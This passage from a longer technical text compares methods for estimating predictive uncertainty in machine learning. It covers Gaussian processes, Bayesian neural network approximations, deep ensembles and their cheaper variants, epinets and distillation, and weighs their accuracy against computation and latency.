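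With $\lambda=\eta=1$, $\sigma^2=0.1$ and a single observation of 1 at $z=0$, the mean at $z=0$ is 0.91 and the variance is 0.09. At $z=1$ the mean is 0.55 and the variance is 0.67. At $z=3$ the mean is close to 0 and the variance is back to almost 1, its value before any data. Epistemic uncertainty therefore rises with distance from the data by construction. How fast it rises depends on the kernel, and if $\eta$ is too large, the intervals will be too narrow in the gaps between data points. Engineers usually choose $\lambda$, $\eta$ and $\sigma^2$ by maximising the probability of the training data, but Scampicchio and colleagues warn that this search can stop at a poor local optimum.

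Most of the computation comes from the $N\times N$ matrix. Factorising it takes on the order of $N^3$ operations, and each variance then takes about $N^2$. Inducing points, which are $M$ chosen inputs with $M$ much smaller than $N$, reduce both counts. The approximation assumes that the training data affect a new prediction only through the function's values at those inputs. Fitting then takes about $NM^2$ operations and each variance about $M^2$. The table gives these counts without constant factors.

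| | 1,000 data points | 10,000 data points | 10,000 data points with 100 inducing points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 100 million |
| One variance | 1 million | 100 million | 10,000 |

With ten times as much data, fitting an exact Gaussian process takes a thousand times as many operations, and computing the variance of each prediction takes a hundred times as many. At 10,000 data points, using 100 inducing points cuts both counts by a factor of 10,000, and the number of operations per variance no longer depends on how much data the system has collected.

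The mean takes much less computation than the variance. After fitting, the system can store the vector $(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}Y$, and each mean then takes about $N$ operations. With 10,000 points, the variance takes about 10,000 times as many operations as the mean, which is one reason to check whether the variance can change the action. A controller that plans 20 steps ahead needs at least 20 variances for every trajectory it considers, and usually a separate Gaussian process for each quantity it predicts. Adding data during operation generally requires factorising $K+\sigma^2I$ again.

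Inducing points can make the error bars less reliable. An early version called Subset of Regressors treats every function value as fully determined by the values at the inducing points, which can make its predictions overconfident. Discarding most of the data may instead overstate the uncertainty. Scampicchio and colleagues describe a compromise called FITC as the most popular method that approximates the prior with inducing points, but note that its accuracy is hard to assess rigorously.

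### Why a neural network has no exact answer

In a Bayesian neural network, the unknown quantity is the full set of weights. A prediction averages over all of them, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

The posterior inside this integral contains $p(D)$, the total probability of the data, which is itself an integral over every possible setting of the weights. Both integrals have exact formulas when the model is linear and the noise is Gaussian, but those formulas don't apply to neural networks because their layers are nonlinear. Adding up values on a grid is also infeasible, because trying ten values for each of only 100 weights would take $10^{100}$ evaluations. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) puts the number of dimensions for modern networks in the millions. The posterior also has many separate peaks,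 meaning very different sets of weights can fit the data about equally well.

The usual way round this is to draw $T$ settings of the weights from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, and average the predictions:

$$p(y\mid x,D)\approx\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p(y\mid x,\theta_t)$$

Each term takes one forward pass. The spread of the predictions across passes estimates epistemic uncertainty, but only roughly when there are few passes. If the predictions are roughly normally distributed, the relative standard error of the variance estimated from $T$ passes is $\sqrt{2/(T-1)}$, which is 47% with ten passes, 26% with thirty and 14% with a hundred.

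### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the most faithful of the sampling methods. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle that moves over a landscape in which more probable settings lie lower. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Partial Differential Equation Parameter Discovery* (2021) describes the method as simulating this motion and recording the particle's position over time. Each sample takes four steps:

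1. Give the particle a random momentum.
2. Follow its motion for many small steps, using the gradient of the log posterior as the force.
3. Accept the end point, or return to the starting point, with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulated motion.
4. Record the weights and start again.

The acceptance step compares the posterior at two points, so the unknown $p(D)$ cancels out. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the wider family of algorithms to which HMC belongs likewise needs only a function proportional to the posterior, which is usually easy to compute.

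HMC requires a lot of computation because the full version computes each gradient over the entire training set. Suppose there are 50,000 training images and each sample takes 1,000 small steps. The gradient for one image takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so one sample takes the equivalent of about 150 million passes. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* spread the sampling over hundreds of TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning.

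All of this happens before the system goes into use. At run time, the system stores $T$ complete sets of weights and makes $T$ passes. For a network with 10 million weights at four bytes each, 30 sets take up 1.2 GB. HMC makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior, and the distribution of its samples approaches the true posterior as the run gets longer, but a finite run can miss some of the peaks. Researchers mainly use HMC to check methods that need less computation. Gillis and Trappenberg report that such approximations often differ substantially from it.

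### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling from the true posterior with an optimisation problem. The designer chooses a simple family of distributions $q(\theta)$ and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The most common choice gives each weight its own normal distribution, independent of all the others. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(D\mid\theta)\bigr]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr)$$

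The first term rewards weights that fit the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, and here it penalises a $q$ that is far from the prior. The hard-to-compute $p(D)$ does not appear because it is the same for every $q$.

The network must store a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, which doubles the number of parameters. Each prediction still takes $T$ passes, each with a fresh draw of the weights.

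Assuming that weights are independent can make the variance of a prediction too small or too large, depending on the input. Suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The closest independent distribution gives each of them a variance of only 0.19. A prediction that depends on the sum of the two weights has a true variance of 3.8, but the approximation gives 0.38, a tenth of the right value. A prediction that depends on their difference has a true variance of 0.2, and the approximation again gives 0.38, nearly twice the right value. The approximation also covers just one peak of the posterior, and Gillis and Trappenberg say this is why variational networks systematically underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

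*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) avoids repeated passes by using a "probabilistic forward pass", which carries a mean and a variance for every unit through the network and produces the predictive distribution in a single pass. This pass does more arithmetic than an ordinary one, and it adds the assumption that the signals inside the network, like the weights, are Gaussian. A nonlinear unit turns a Gaussian input into a non-Gaussian output, so at each layer the method substitutes a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as that output.

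### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a network's units to zero on each pass, so that the network does not come to depend on any single unit. Engineers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on and running $T$ passes, each with different units missing. For a network that predicts one number, with output $f_t$ on pass $t$, the predictive variance is

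$$\mathrm{Var}(y)\approx\frac{1}{\tau}+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t^2-\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t\Bigr)^2$$

Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary dropout training can be interpreted as variational inference for a deep Gaussian process (a stack of Gaussian processes). In the approximate posterior, the weights leaving each unit are either all at their learned values or all zero. In the formula for the predictive variance, the constant $1/\tau$ represents the noise in the data, and the remaining terms are the variance across forward passes with dropout.

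The main appeal of Monte Carlo dropout is convenience, since it needs no extra memory and works with any network trained with dropout. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel, so the delay need not grow with the number of passes, although the total computation does. Thompson sampling, however, needs only one draw from the posterior. *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) makes that draw with a single random dropout mask and notes that this adds no overhead.

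### Whether dropout measures ignorance

Osband and colleagues object that dropout's variance does not have to shrink as data accumulate. They prove that duplicating every record in the training set does not change the output distribution of a network trained with a fixed dropout rate. Training minimises an average over the data, and duplication leaves that average unchanged.

A network with a single weight shows the effect. Suppose its input is always 1, and the observed values average 2 with a noise variance of 1. Dropout removes the unit on 10% of passes. After training, the network outputs 2 on 90% of passes and 0 on the rest, so the standard deviation across passes is 0.6. It stays at 0.6 as the number of records grows from 100 to 10,000, while the exact posterior standard deviation, with a prior variance of 1, falls from 0.1 to 0.01. An advertising service that used such a network for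 Thompson sampling would keep showing worse advertisements long after it had enough data to identify the best one.

Osband and colleagues call their result "somewhat contrived", and one reply to it is to let the network learn the dropout rate, as Gal, Hron and Kendall did in *Concrete Dropout* (2017). Their training objective contains a term that pushes the rate towards 0.5, but its influence fades as the data grow. They tested the idea on noisy points scattered around a straight line. With 10 points, the learned rates were close to 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000, the rates had fallen to between 0.2 and 0.4, the epistemic uncertainty had also fallen, and the estimated standard deviation of the noise had approached its true value of 1. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, proves that in linear regression the best dropout rate goes to zero as the amount of data goes to infinity.

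Learning the dropout rate makes the uncertainty shrink, but not necessarily at the right speed. For the one-weight network, the formulas in *Deep Insights* give a best dropout rate of about one in 80 million after only ten records. The reported uncertainty is then almost zero, while the exact posterior standard deviation is still 0.30. This happens because dropout can represent only two possibilities for this weight, zero and the learned value, and ten records are enough to rule out zero. Osband and colleagues point out that, in general, learning the rate does not guarantee how close the result will be to exact Bayesian inference. *Deep Insights* also reports mixed results for deep networks. In one setting, the training objective favoured a rate of 0.5 over no dropout, although the network without dropout gave the test data a higher probability.

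How accurate uncertainty estimates must be depends on whether a decision uses their ranking or their size. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that dropout compressed its estimates of epistemic uncertainty into a fairly narrow range. Such estimates may be good enough for picking out the most uncertain of several inputs, for example to decide which one a person should label next, but a rule that brakes when a probability exceeds 0.001 needs the actual value.

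Dropout can also fail to flag unfamiliar inputs. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted a known curve from 15, 50 or 150 noisy points, with a gap in the middle of the data. The intervals from a Gaussian process and from a Bayesian neural network sampled with a form of HMC widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while those from dropout stayed about the same width everywhere. In a two-dimensional version, the dropout network made large errors inside the empty region but reported the same variance as elsewhere. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starting points produced the expected widening, but that is a kind of ensemble, the main rival to Bayesian methods.

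These were small networks on artificial problems, and Djupskås and colleagues say more experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method. Gal and Ghahramani had a more encouraging result on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Far beyond the end of the data, an ordinary network made a confident but senseless prediction. With dropout left on, the prediction was still senseless but came with a wide uncertainty band. When they used a different activation function, the nonlinear step applied by each unit, they plotted eight standard deviations instead of two to make the band visible. The size of the uncertainty therefore depended heavily on the activation function, a design choice unrelated to the amount of data.

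The Bayesian interpretation of dropout, which Ghahramani co-proposed, also has theoretical problems. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, find that the quantity dropout is supposed to minimise is ill-defined. The dropout distribution puts all its probability on isolated settings of the weights, where a continuous posterior has none, so the usual measure of distance between the two fails. Dropout still produces varied predictions with little computation, but a system that acts on their spread needs evidence from its own data that the spread is about the right size.

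### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that has been trained in the ordinary way. It assumes that near the trained weights $\hat\theta$ the posterior looks like a Gaussian, and it takes the width from the curvature of the training loss:

$$p(\theta\mid D)\approx\mathcal{N}\bigl(\hat\theta,\;H^{-1}\bigr)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data constrain that weight tightly, so its variance is small.

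The two advertisements from the Thompson sampling example show when the approximation is accurate. For the one with 60 successes and 40 failures, it gives the success rate a standard deviation of 0.049, against an exact value of 0.048. For the one with a single success and a single failure, it gives 0.35 instead of 0.22 and puts about 16% of the probability on impossible rates below 0 or above 1. The approximation is least accurate when data are scarce, which is also when epistemic uncertainty is largest.

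For a network with a million weights, the full Hessian has a trillion entries and needs 4 TB of storage at four bytes each. Practical versions therefore keep only part of its structure, for example by treating the layers as independent. To make a prediction, the system can draw weights from the Gaussian and run $T$ passes, or it can approximate the network as linear in its weights around $\hat\theta$ and compute the variance from a formula. The linear method takes one forward pass, plus one backward pass per output to find how sensitive that output is to each weight. Both methods consider only weights near $\hat\theta$ and ignore other solutions that fit the data equally well.

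### One pass: last-layer and distance-aware methods

Most of the computation in a large network goes into turning the input into features, the numbers that enter the last layer. Last-layer Laplace treats everything before that layer as fixed and applies the approximation only to the last layer's weights. If $\phi(x)$ is the vector of features and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the last layer's weights, the epistemic variance of a single output is

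$$v(x)=\phi(x)^\top\,\Sigma\,\phi(x)$$

With 512 features, $\Sigma$ has about 262,000 entries and fits in roughly 1 MB. The formula takes a similar number of multiplications, compared with billions for a forward pass through a large image network. The system computes the features only once, so the total computation is about that of one forward pass. An engineer can also add the method to an existing network without retraining it.

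This leaves out uncertainty about the features themselves. The network in the earlier example has seen hardly anyone on crutches, and its features for such a person might barely differ from those for someone walking normally. The last layer would then receive familiar numbers, and the variance would stay low. He and colleagues conclude that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires features that reflect the distances between samples.

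Distance-aware methods are designed to provide such features. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) limits how much each layer can stretch the distances between its inputs. In networks with connections that skip layers, this limit also keeps a layer from squeezing different inputs together. SNGP then replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance grows as the features move away from the training data.

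To turn that variance into a probability without sampling, SNGP moves the prediction towards even odds. For a choice between two classes, the standard approximation is

$$p\approx s\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

where $m$ is the mean of the network's raw score, $v$ is its variance and $s$ is the logistic function that converts a score to a probability. A score of 3 with no variance gives a probability of 95%. With a variance of 10, the same score gives 79%.

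Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) uses similarly constrained features but does not change the last layer. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. A low density for a new input under these Gaussians indicates epistemic uncertainty, while the ordinary class probabilities measure aleatoric uncertainty. Because the density is not a probability of any outcome, a designer cannot use it directly in an expected-loss calculation. The designer can still use it to trigger a cautious action, such as slowing down, but has to set the threshold from data.

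SNGP and DDU each rely on a single trained network, so neither captures the disagreement between separate solutions that fit the data. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the reliability of such single-pass estimates depends on the network's architecture and training.

### What each method costs

In the table, $T$ is the number of sampled passes, $N$ the number of data points and $M$ the number of inducing points.

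| Method | Passes per prediction | Extra memory | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | No network | A mean and a small covariance matrix | Linear system, Gaussian noise with known variances |
| Gaussian process | No network, about $N^2$ operations per variance | An $N\times N$ matrix | The kernel suits the function |
| Gaussian process with inducing points | No network, about $M^2$ operations per variance | $M\times M$ matrices | The inducing points summarise the data |
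| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | $T$ | $T$ sets of weights | The run was long enough to cover the posterior |
| Variational inference | $T$, or one longer pass that carries variances | As much again as the weights | Weights are independent and Gaussian |
| Monte Carlo dropout | $T$ | None | Each unit's weights are at their learned values or zero |
| Laplace, whole network | $T$, or one pass plus a backward pass per output | An approximate curvature matrix | The posterior is Gaussian around one solution |
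| Last-layer Laplace | About 1 | A covariance matrix for the last layer | The features are right |
| SNGP | About 1 | A covariance matrix for the new last layer | Distances between features reflect differences between inputs |
| DDU | About 1 | A mean and a covariance matrix per class | Unfamiliar inputs have a low feature density |

Besides these counts, the real latency depends on how many passes the hardware can run at once and how quickly it can fetch data from memory. A Gaussian process with 10,000 data points needs about 100 million operations to compute one variance. A processor that performs a trillion operations a second could finish them in 0.1 ms. But a full 10,000 by 10,000 matrix takes up 800 MB at eight bytes per entry, and reading it from memory at 100 GB a second takes 8 ms, which is eight control periods for a robot arm that needs a command every millisecond.

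## Ensembles and their cheaper substitutes

Dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation each describe one trained solution and its surroundings. A deep ensemble instead trains several networks separately and treats the differences between their predictions as epistemic uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed it as a simpler alternative to Bayesian networks. The basic recipe has four steps:

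1. Design a network that outputs a distribution, such as class probabilities or a mean and a variance, and train it with a proper scoring rule such as NLL.
2. Start $M$ copies from different random weights. The recommended default is five.
3. Train every copy on the full training set, shuffled differently each time.
4. Average the predicted distributions.

Older ensemble methods trained each member on a random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made neural networks worse, because a resample the size of the original contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

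When member $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, the variance of the averaged distribution is

$$\bar\sigma^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

This is the law of total variance again, with ensemble members in place of posterior draws, so the first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic. For convenience, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the averaged distribution with a single normal curve that has the same mean and variance, but this changes the tail probabilities. For the three predictions in the earlier pedestrian example, averaging the tail probabilities gives a 0.8% chance that the pedestrian is in the road, while the single normal curve gives 1.2%.

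### Why different starts give different networks

Averaging cancels only the errors that members do not share. If each member's error has variance $v$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average has variance

$$v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

With five members and a correlation of 0.9, averaging removes 8% of the variance. With a correlation of 0.2, it removes 64%.

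Separate random starts keep the correlation down because a network's training loss has many low regions, and each start tends to lead to a different one. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested this with image classifiers. Networks from different starts had almost unrelated weights and often chose different labels. Fort and colleagues also made variants of a single trained network, using dropout, two kinds of Gaussian noise and steps in random directions, and the variants' predictions stayed close to the original's. At similar accuracy, separately started networks disagreed more than these variants did, and the gap was wider on harder datasets.

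The variance between ensemble members can still differ from the posterior variance. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a formula for the variance between models that fit their training data exactly. In the linear case, the variance at input $x$ is $\alpha^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$, where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the starting weights and $Px$ is the part of $x$ orthogonal to all the training inputs. The variance therefore grows for unfamiliar inputs, as it should, but doubling $\alpha$ quadruples it even when the data are the same. A small ensemble also adds sampling error. With five members, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of 71%, by the same formula as for sampled passes.

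### Splitting uncertainty with entropy

For classification, researchers usually split uncertainty with entropy instead of variance. The entropy of a yes/no outcome with probability $p$ is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 1 bit when $p$ is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. If $\bar p$ is the members' average probability, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

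The remainder $I$ is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member. It is zero when all members give the same probability. The table applies the formula to four ensembles.

| Members' probabilities | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Many, spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
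| Four at 0 and one at 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.005 |

The braking rule uses only the average, so it treats the first three ensembles alike. Whether the members disagree matters for a system that can ask a person, consult another sensor or collect more data. Those steps could resolve the disagreement when one member gives 0.9 and the other gives 0.1, but they may not help if both correctly give 0.5.

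*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) objects that the epistemic term is not highest when the model knows least. Many statisticians would represent complete ignorance about a probability with a uniform distribution from 0 to 1. The epistemic term is then 0.28 bits, about half its value for two ensemble members that predict 0.9 and 0.1. The aleatoric term is also only a guess. For the same two members it is 0.47 bits, but if the true probability is 0.5, the actual randomness is 1 bit.

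*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) analyses a further problem with small ensembles. With $N$ members, some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are impossible when the aleatoric part is below $1/N$ bits. When all members are confident, the formula always makes the aleatoric term larger than the epistemic one. In the last row of the table, for example, the average risk of 0.2% is twice the braking threshold and comes entirely from one dissenting member, yet the formula counts more than three-quarters of the uncertainty as aleatoric. An alarm triggered by high epistemic uncertainty would probably not go off.

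Larger networks make more confident predictions, so they run into this limit more often. In experiments by Christensen and colleagues, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% in the largest image classifiers and rose when members were added to the ensemble. Another explanation for the decline, from Kirsch's *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), is that a large network may already behave like an average of many smaller ones. If each member averaged ten independent sub-networks, the variance between members would be a tenth of that between the sub-networks. Kirsch recovered some of the lost disagreement by extracting varied sub-models from large networks.

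Young challenges the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would reduce. In one example, all the training data come from daytime, when the outcome is a coin toss, while at night a hidden switch fully determines it. Applied to the exact posterior, the entropy formula gives 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty at night. No amount of daytime data reduces it, but one observation at night removes it. Young also proves that networks trained across many such problems all converge on the best average answer, here 50%, so their disagreement falls to zero while the epistemic uncertainty is still 1 bit.

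Members can also share a mistake. If every member is too simple to follow a curve, they may all fit the same wrong line and treat the misfit as noise. *Position* (2025) shows deep ensembles overstating aleatoric and understating epistemic uncertainty in this way. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found a similar failure in a simulated robot that pushes a block. When they made the floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position grew 2.79-fold, but disagreement among three predictors fell to 0.77 times its former level. All three had learned to ignore how the block responded to a push, which was the evidence that the floor had changed.

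Despite these objections, *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) keeps the entropy measure because it has worked well for choosing which examples to label and for detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* also concludes that such quantities can help to select data even when they are poor estimates of what they are meant to measure. Those tasks only require ranking the inputs, but a controller relies on the value itself if it takes 0.005 bits as proof that it has nothing left to learn.

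### The slowest member sets the latency

An ensemble multiplies training, memory and run-time computation by the number of members. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained one image classifier with 11.2 million parameters in 15 minutes. An ensemble of four such classifiers had 44.7 million parameters and took 75 minutes to train. Training happens before the system has to meet its deadlines, and the members can train on separate machines. At run time, five members that each take 20 ms and run in sequence need 100 ms, which is five control periods for the humanoid robot and the advertising service's entire time limit.

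Giving each member its own server brings the typical latency back to about one pass, but the average is not complete until the slowest member finishes. If each of ten servers is slow on 1% of requests, independently of the others, the share of requests that wait for at least one slow server is

$$1-0.99^{10}\approx 9.6\%$$

For only 1% of ensemble requests to be slow, each server can be slow on only about 0.1% of its requests. The ensemble's 99th-percentile latency is therefore about the same as a single server's 99.9th-percentile latency, which can be much longer than that server's 99th.

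One remedy is to average only the predictions that have arrived. If the system needs any nine of the ten, 0.4% of requests have to wait, and if it needs any eight, about 0.01% do. Leaving out one member usually changes the average very little, but the exceptions matter for safety. If nine members give a collision risk of zero and the tenth gives 2%, the average is 0.2% and the car should brake, but it won't if the tenth prediction is left out, because the average is then zero.

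The calculation also assumes that the servers slow down independently. If a congested network delays all ten at once, fewer requests are late overall, but those that are may have no predictions to average. Answering early saves only waiting time, because every server still has to do its share of the computation.

### Sharing weights between members

The cheaper versions put several members inside one network. *BatchEnsemble* (2020) gives all members a shared weight matrix $W$ in each layer and lets member $i$ adjust it with two short vectors, $r_i$ and $s_i$:

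$$W_i=W\circ(r_i s_i^\top),\qquad W_i x=r_i\circ\bigl(W(s_i\circ x)\bigr)$$

Here $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. Each member scales the layer's inputs, applies the shared weights and scales the outputs. The network processes one copy of the input per member in a single batch. *TabM* (2024) notes that with $k$ members the running time can grow by much less than a factor of $k$, because the members share weights and run in parallel.

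The scaling limits how much members can differ, because each member can strengthen or weaken an entire input or output but cannot change one connection on its own. When Zamyatin and colleagues trained four-member ensembles on small photographs, the average disagreement was 0.002 for BatchEnsemble, 0.022 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.037 for a deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble's NLL was 0.230, close to the 0.237 of a single network, while the deep ensemble reached 0.152. Training BatchEnsemble still took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble, because every member had to see every example. The original BatchEnsemble experiments had better results with larger networks and longer training. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of that difference to scale, so their result doesn't show how much the members of a larger BatchEnsemble would differ.

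A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network has several input slots and one output for each slot. During training, the slots receive different images, and each output must predict the label for its own slot. Each output therefore learns to ignore the other slots' images and to rely on a partly separate pathway through the network. After training, the system puts the same image in every slot and gets several predictions from one pass. The pathways share a limited number of units, so a small network has room for only a few distinct ensemble members.

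Packed-Ensembles divide a network's layers into separate groups, so that several narrow networks run side by side in a single pass. Each member has its own weights and random initialization, which preserves the main source of variety in a deep ensemble. Four members at half the original width together use as many weights as one full-width network, but none of them can represent as complicated a function.

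Last-layer heads share every layer except the final one, so they add almost no computation. However, an unfamiliar input whose features look familiar will probably mislead every head, just as it misleads last-layer Laplace. Different random starts also produce less variety among heads than among full networks. With fixed features, the usual training loss for a linear last layer is convex, so fully trained heads tend to make the same predictions wherever the data determine the answer.

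A designer can instead split the network earlier. If the shared part accounts for 80% of one pass's computation and five branches each repeat the remaining 20%, a prediction takes the computation of 1.8 passes, compared with five for a full ensemble. Gillis and Trappenberg describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and diversity, and they consider it an open question how much variety the heads can retain when they share features.

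The table compares four-member versions of one hidden layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs.

| Method | Weights stored | Multiplications per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 million | 1 million |
| Deep ensemble | 4 million | 4 million |
| BatchEnsemble | 1.008 million | About 4 million |
| MIMO | 1 million | 1 million |
| Packed-Ensembles, members at half width | 1 million | 1 million |
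| Last-layer heads | 1 million | 1 million |

BatchEnsemble saves memory but hardly any arithmetic, so it helps most when a processor has spare capacity, and much less on a busy server that already fills its batches with other requests. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that includes BatchEnsemble, MIMO and Packed-Ensembles, so engineers can try them without writing them from scratch.

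### The epinet

Thompson sampling needs more variety than five members can provide. Suppose a new advertisement has a 5% posterior probability of being the best one. If the members are independent draws from the posterior, there is a 77% chance that none of the five favours it, in which case the service would not show it until retraining changed their predictions. With 100 members, the chance is 0.6%. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (Jeon, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) also puts the number of members needed at around 100, which is far too many for a recommendation system as large as Facebook's.

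An epinet is a small network added to a large one to generate any number of such draws. It works as follows:

1. The large base network processes the input $x$ once, producing features $\phi(x)$ and an ordinary prediction $\mu(x)$.
2. The system draws a random index $z$, for example a short vector of normally distributed numbers.
3. The epinet takes the features and the index and computes a correction $\sigma(\phi(x),z)$.
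4. The sum of the two is one plausible prediction:

$$f(x,z)=\mu(x)+\sigma(\phi(x),z)$$

Each additional prediction requires only a new index and another run of the small network, the epinet. If the base network takes 20 ms and the epinet 0.2 ms, thirty predictions take 26 ms instead of 600 ms, because the base network runs only once. Averaging over many indices gives the predictive distribution. Thompson sampling needs one index per round, which the system uses for every option so that it compares them under the same draw.

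In the original design, part of the epinet has fixed random weights, so its output varies with $z$ from the start. Training adjusts the other part to cancel this variation wherever it conflicts with the data. Far from the data, nothing forces the two parts to cancel, so the predictions still vary with $z$. Osband and colleagues had earlier used the same idea in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they added a fixed random network to each member of an ensemble.

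Jeon and colleagues point out that a deep ensemble fits the same description, with $z$ as the number of the chosen member. Dropout fits too, with $z$ as the random mask. An epinet has the advantage that most of its computation does not depend on $z$, but it therefore relies on the base network's features, just as last-layer heads do. Meta has tested an epinet on live video recommendations.

### Distilling an ensemble into one network

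Distillation moves nearly all the ensemble's cost to the period before the system goes into use. An engineer trains the ensemble, records its average prediction $\bar p(x)$ for a large set of inputs and trains a single "student" network to reproduce those averages. For a yes/no outcome, the student's output $q(x)$ minimises the average of

$$-\bar p(x)\log q(x)-\bigl(1-\bar p(x)\bigr)\log\bigl(1-q(x)\bigr)$$

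The minimum for each input is at $q(x)=\bar p(x)$. The student then predicts in one pass with one set of weights, so the system no longer has to wait for the slowest ensemble member. The average is enough for a single braking decision.

A student trained on the average of the members' predictions does not learn how far the members disagreed. Two members that predict 0.9 and 0.1 give it the same target as two that both predict 0.5. The student can keep that information by predicting a distribution over the members' probabilities. For the predictions 0.9 and 0.1, a Beta distribution with both parameters at about 0.28 matches their mean and variance. For Thompson sampling, an engineer can instead train the student to imitate the choices that the sampling would make.

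Neither kind of student is reliable on inputs unlike those used for distillation. Members of an ensemble usually agree on their own training images, so a student trained only on those images gets few examples of disagreement. Suppose five members are given an image of a person on crutches at night and estimate the probability that the person will step into the road as 0.99, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. The ensemble's average is 0.5. The student was never trained on the ensemble's output for such an image and extrapolates as any single network would, so it could just as easily output 0.01.

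Adding more varied images to the distillation set helps, and they need no labels because the ensemble supplies the targets. But the designer has to choose these images in advance, and they must resemble the unfamiliar cases the car will encounter. The members of a full ensemble can still disagree about a situation nobody anticipated.

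## Models that output a distribution in one pass

A distilled student predicts in one pass, but an engineer must first train a whole ensemble to distil. A network can instead learn to output a distribution directly from the data. This requires a few extra outputs in the last layer and a different training loss, so the latency is almost the same as an ordinary network's. The loss determines what the extra outputs measure, and in one popular design they do not measure what their name suggests.

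### A mean and a variance

The simplest version assumes that each outcome is a function of the input plus noise, $y=f(x)+\epsilon(x)$. He and colleagues call the noise heteroscedastic when it depends on the input, as it does if a camera locates distant pedestrians less accurately than near ones. The network outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$. Training minimises the NLL of a normal distribution, which is, apart from a constant,

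$$\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2(x)+\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

Raising the predicted variance shrinks the second term but increases the first. If the squared error in similar situations averages 0.09 m², the average loss is lowest when the predicted variance is also 0.09 m². The network therefore learns the noise level from ordinary data, without labels for the noise.

With this loss, each example changes the predicted mean in proportion to its error divided by the predicted variance, so a 10 cm error counts 11 times as much where the predicted standard deviation is 0.3 m as where it is 1 m. If the network fits some situations badly at first, it can raise the predicted variance there, which slows improvement in the mean. Gillis and Trappenberg list a correction called β-NLL, which multiplies each example's loss by its predicted variance raised to the power β. Training treats the multiplier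 as a constant, so with β = 1 the network learns the mean as it would under squared error.

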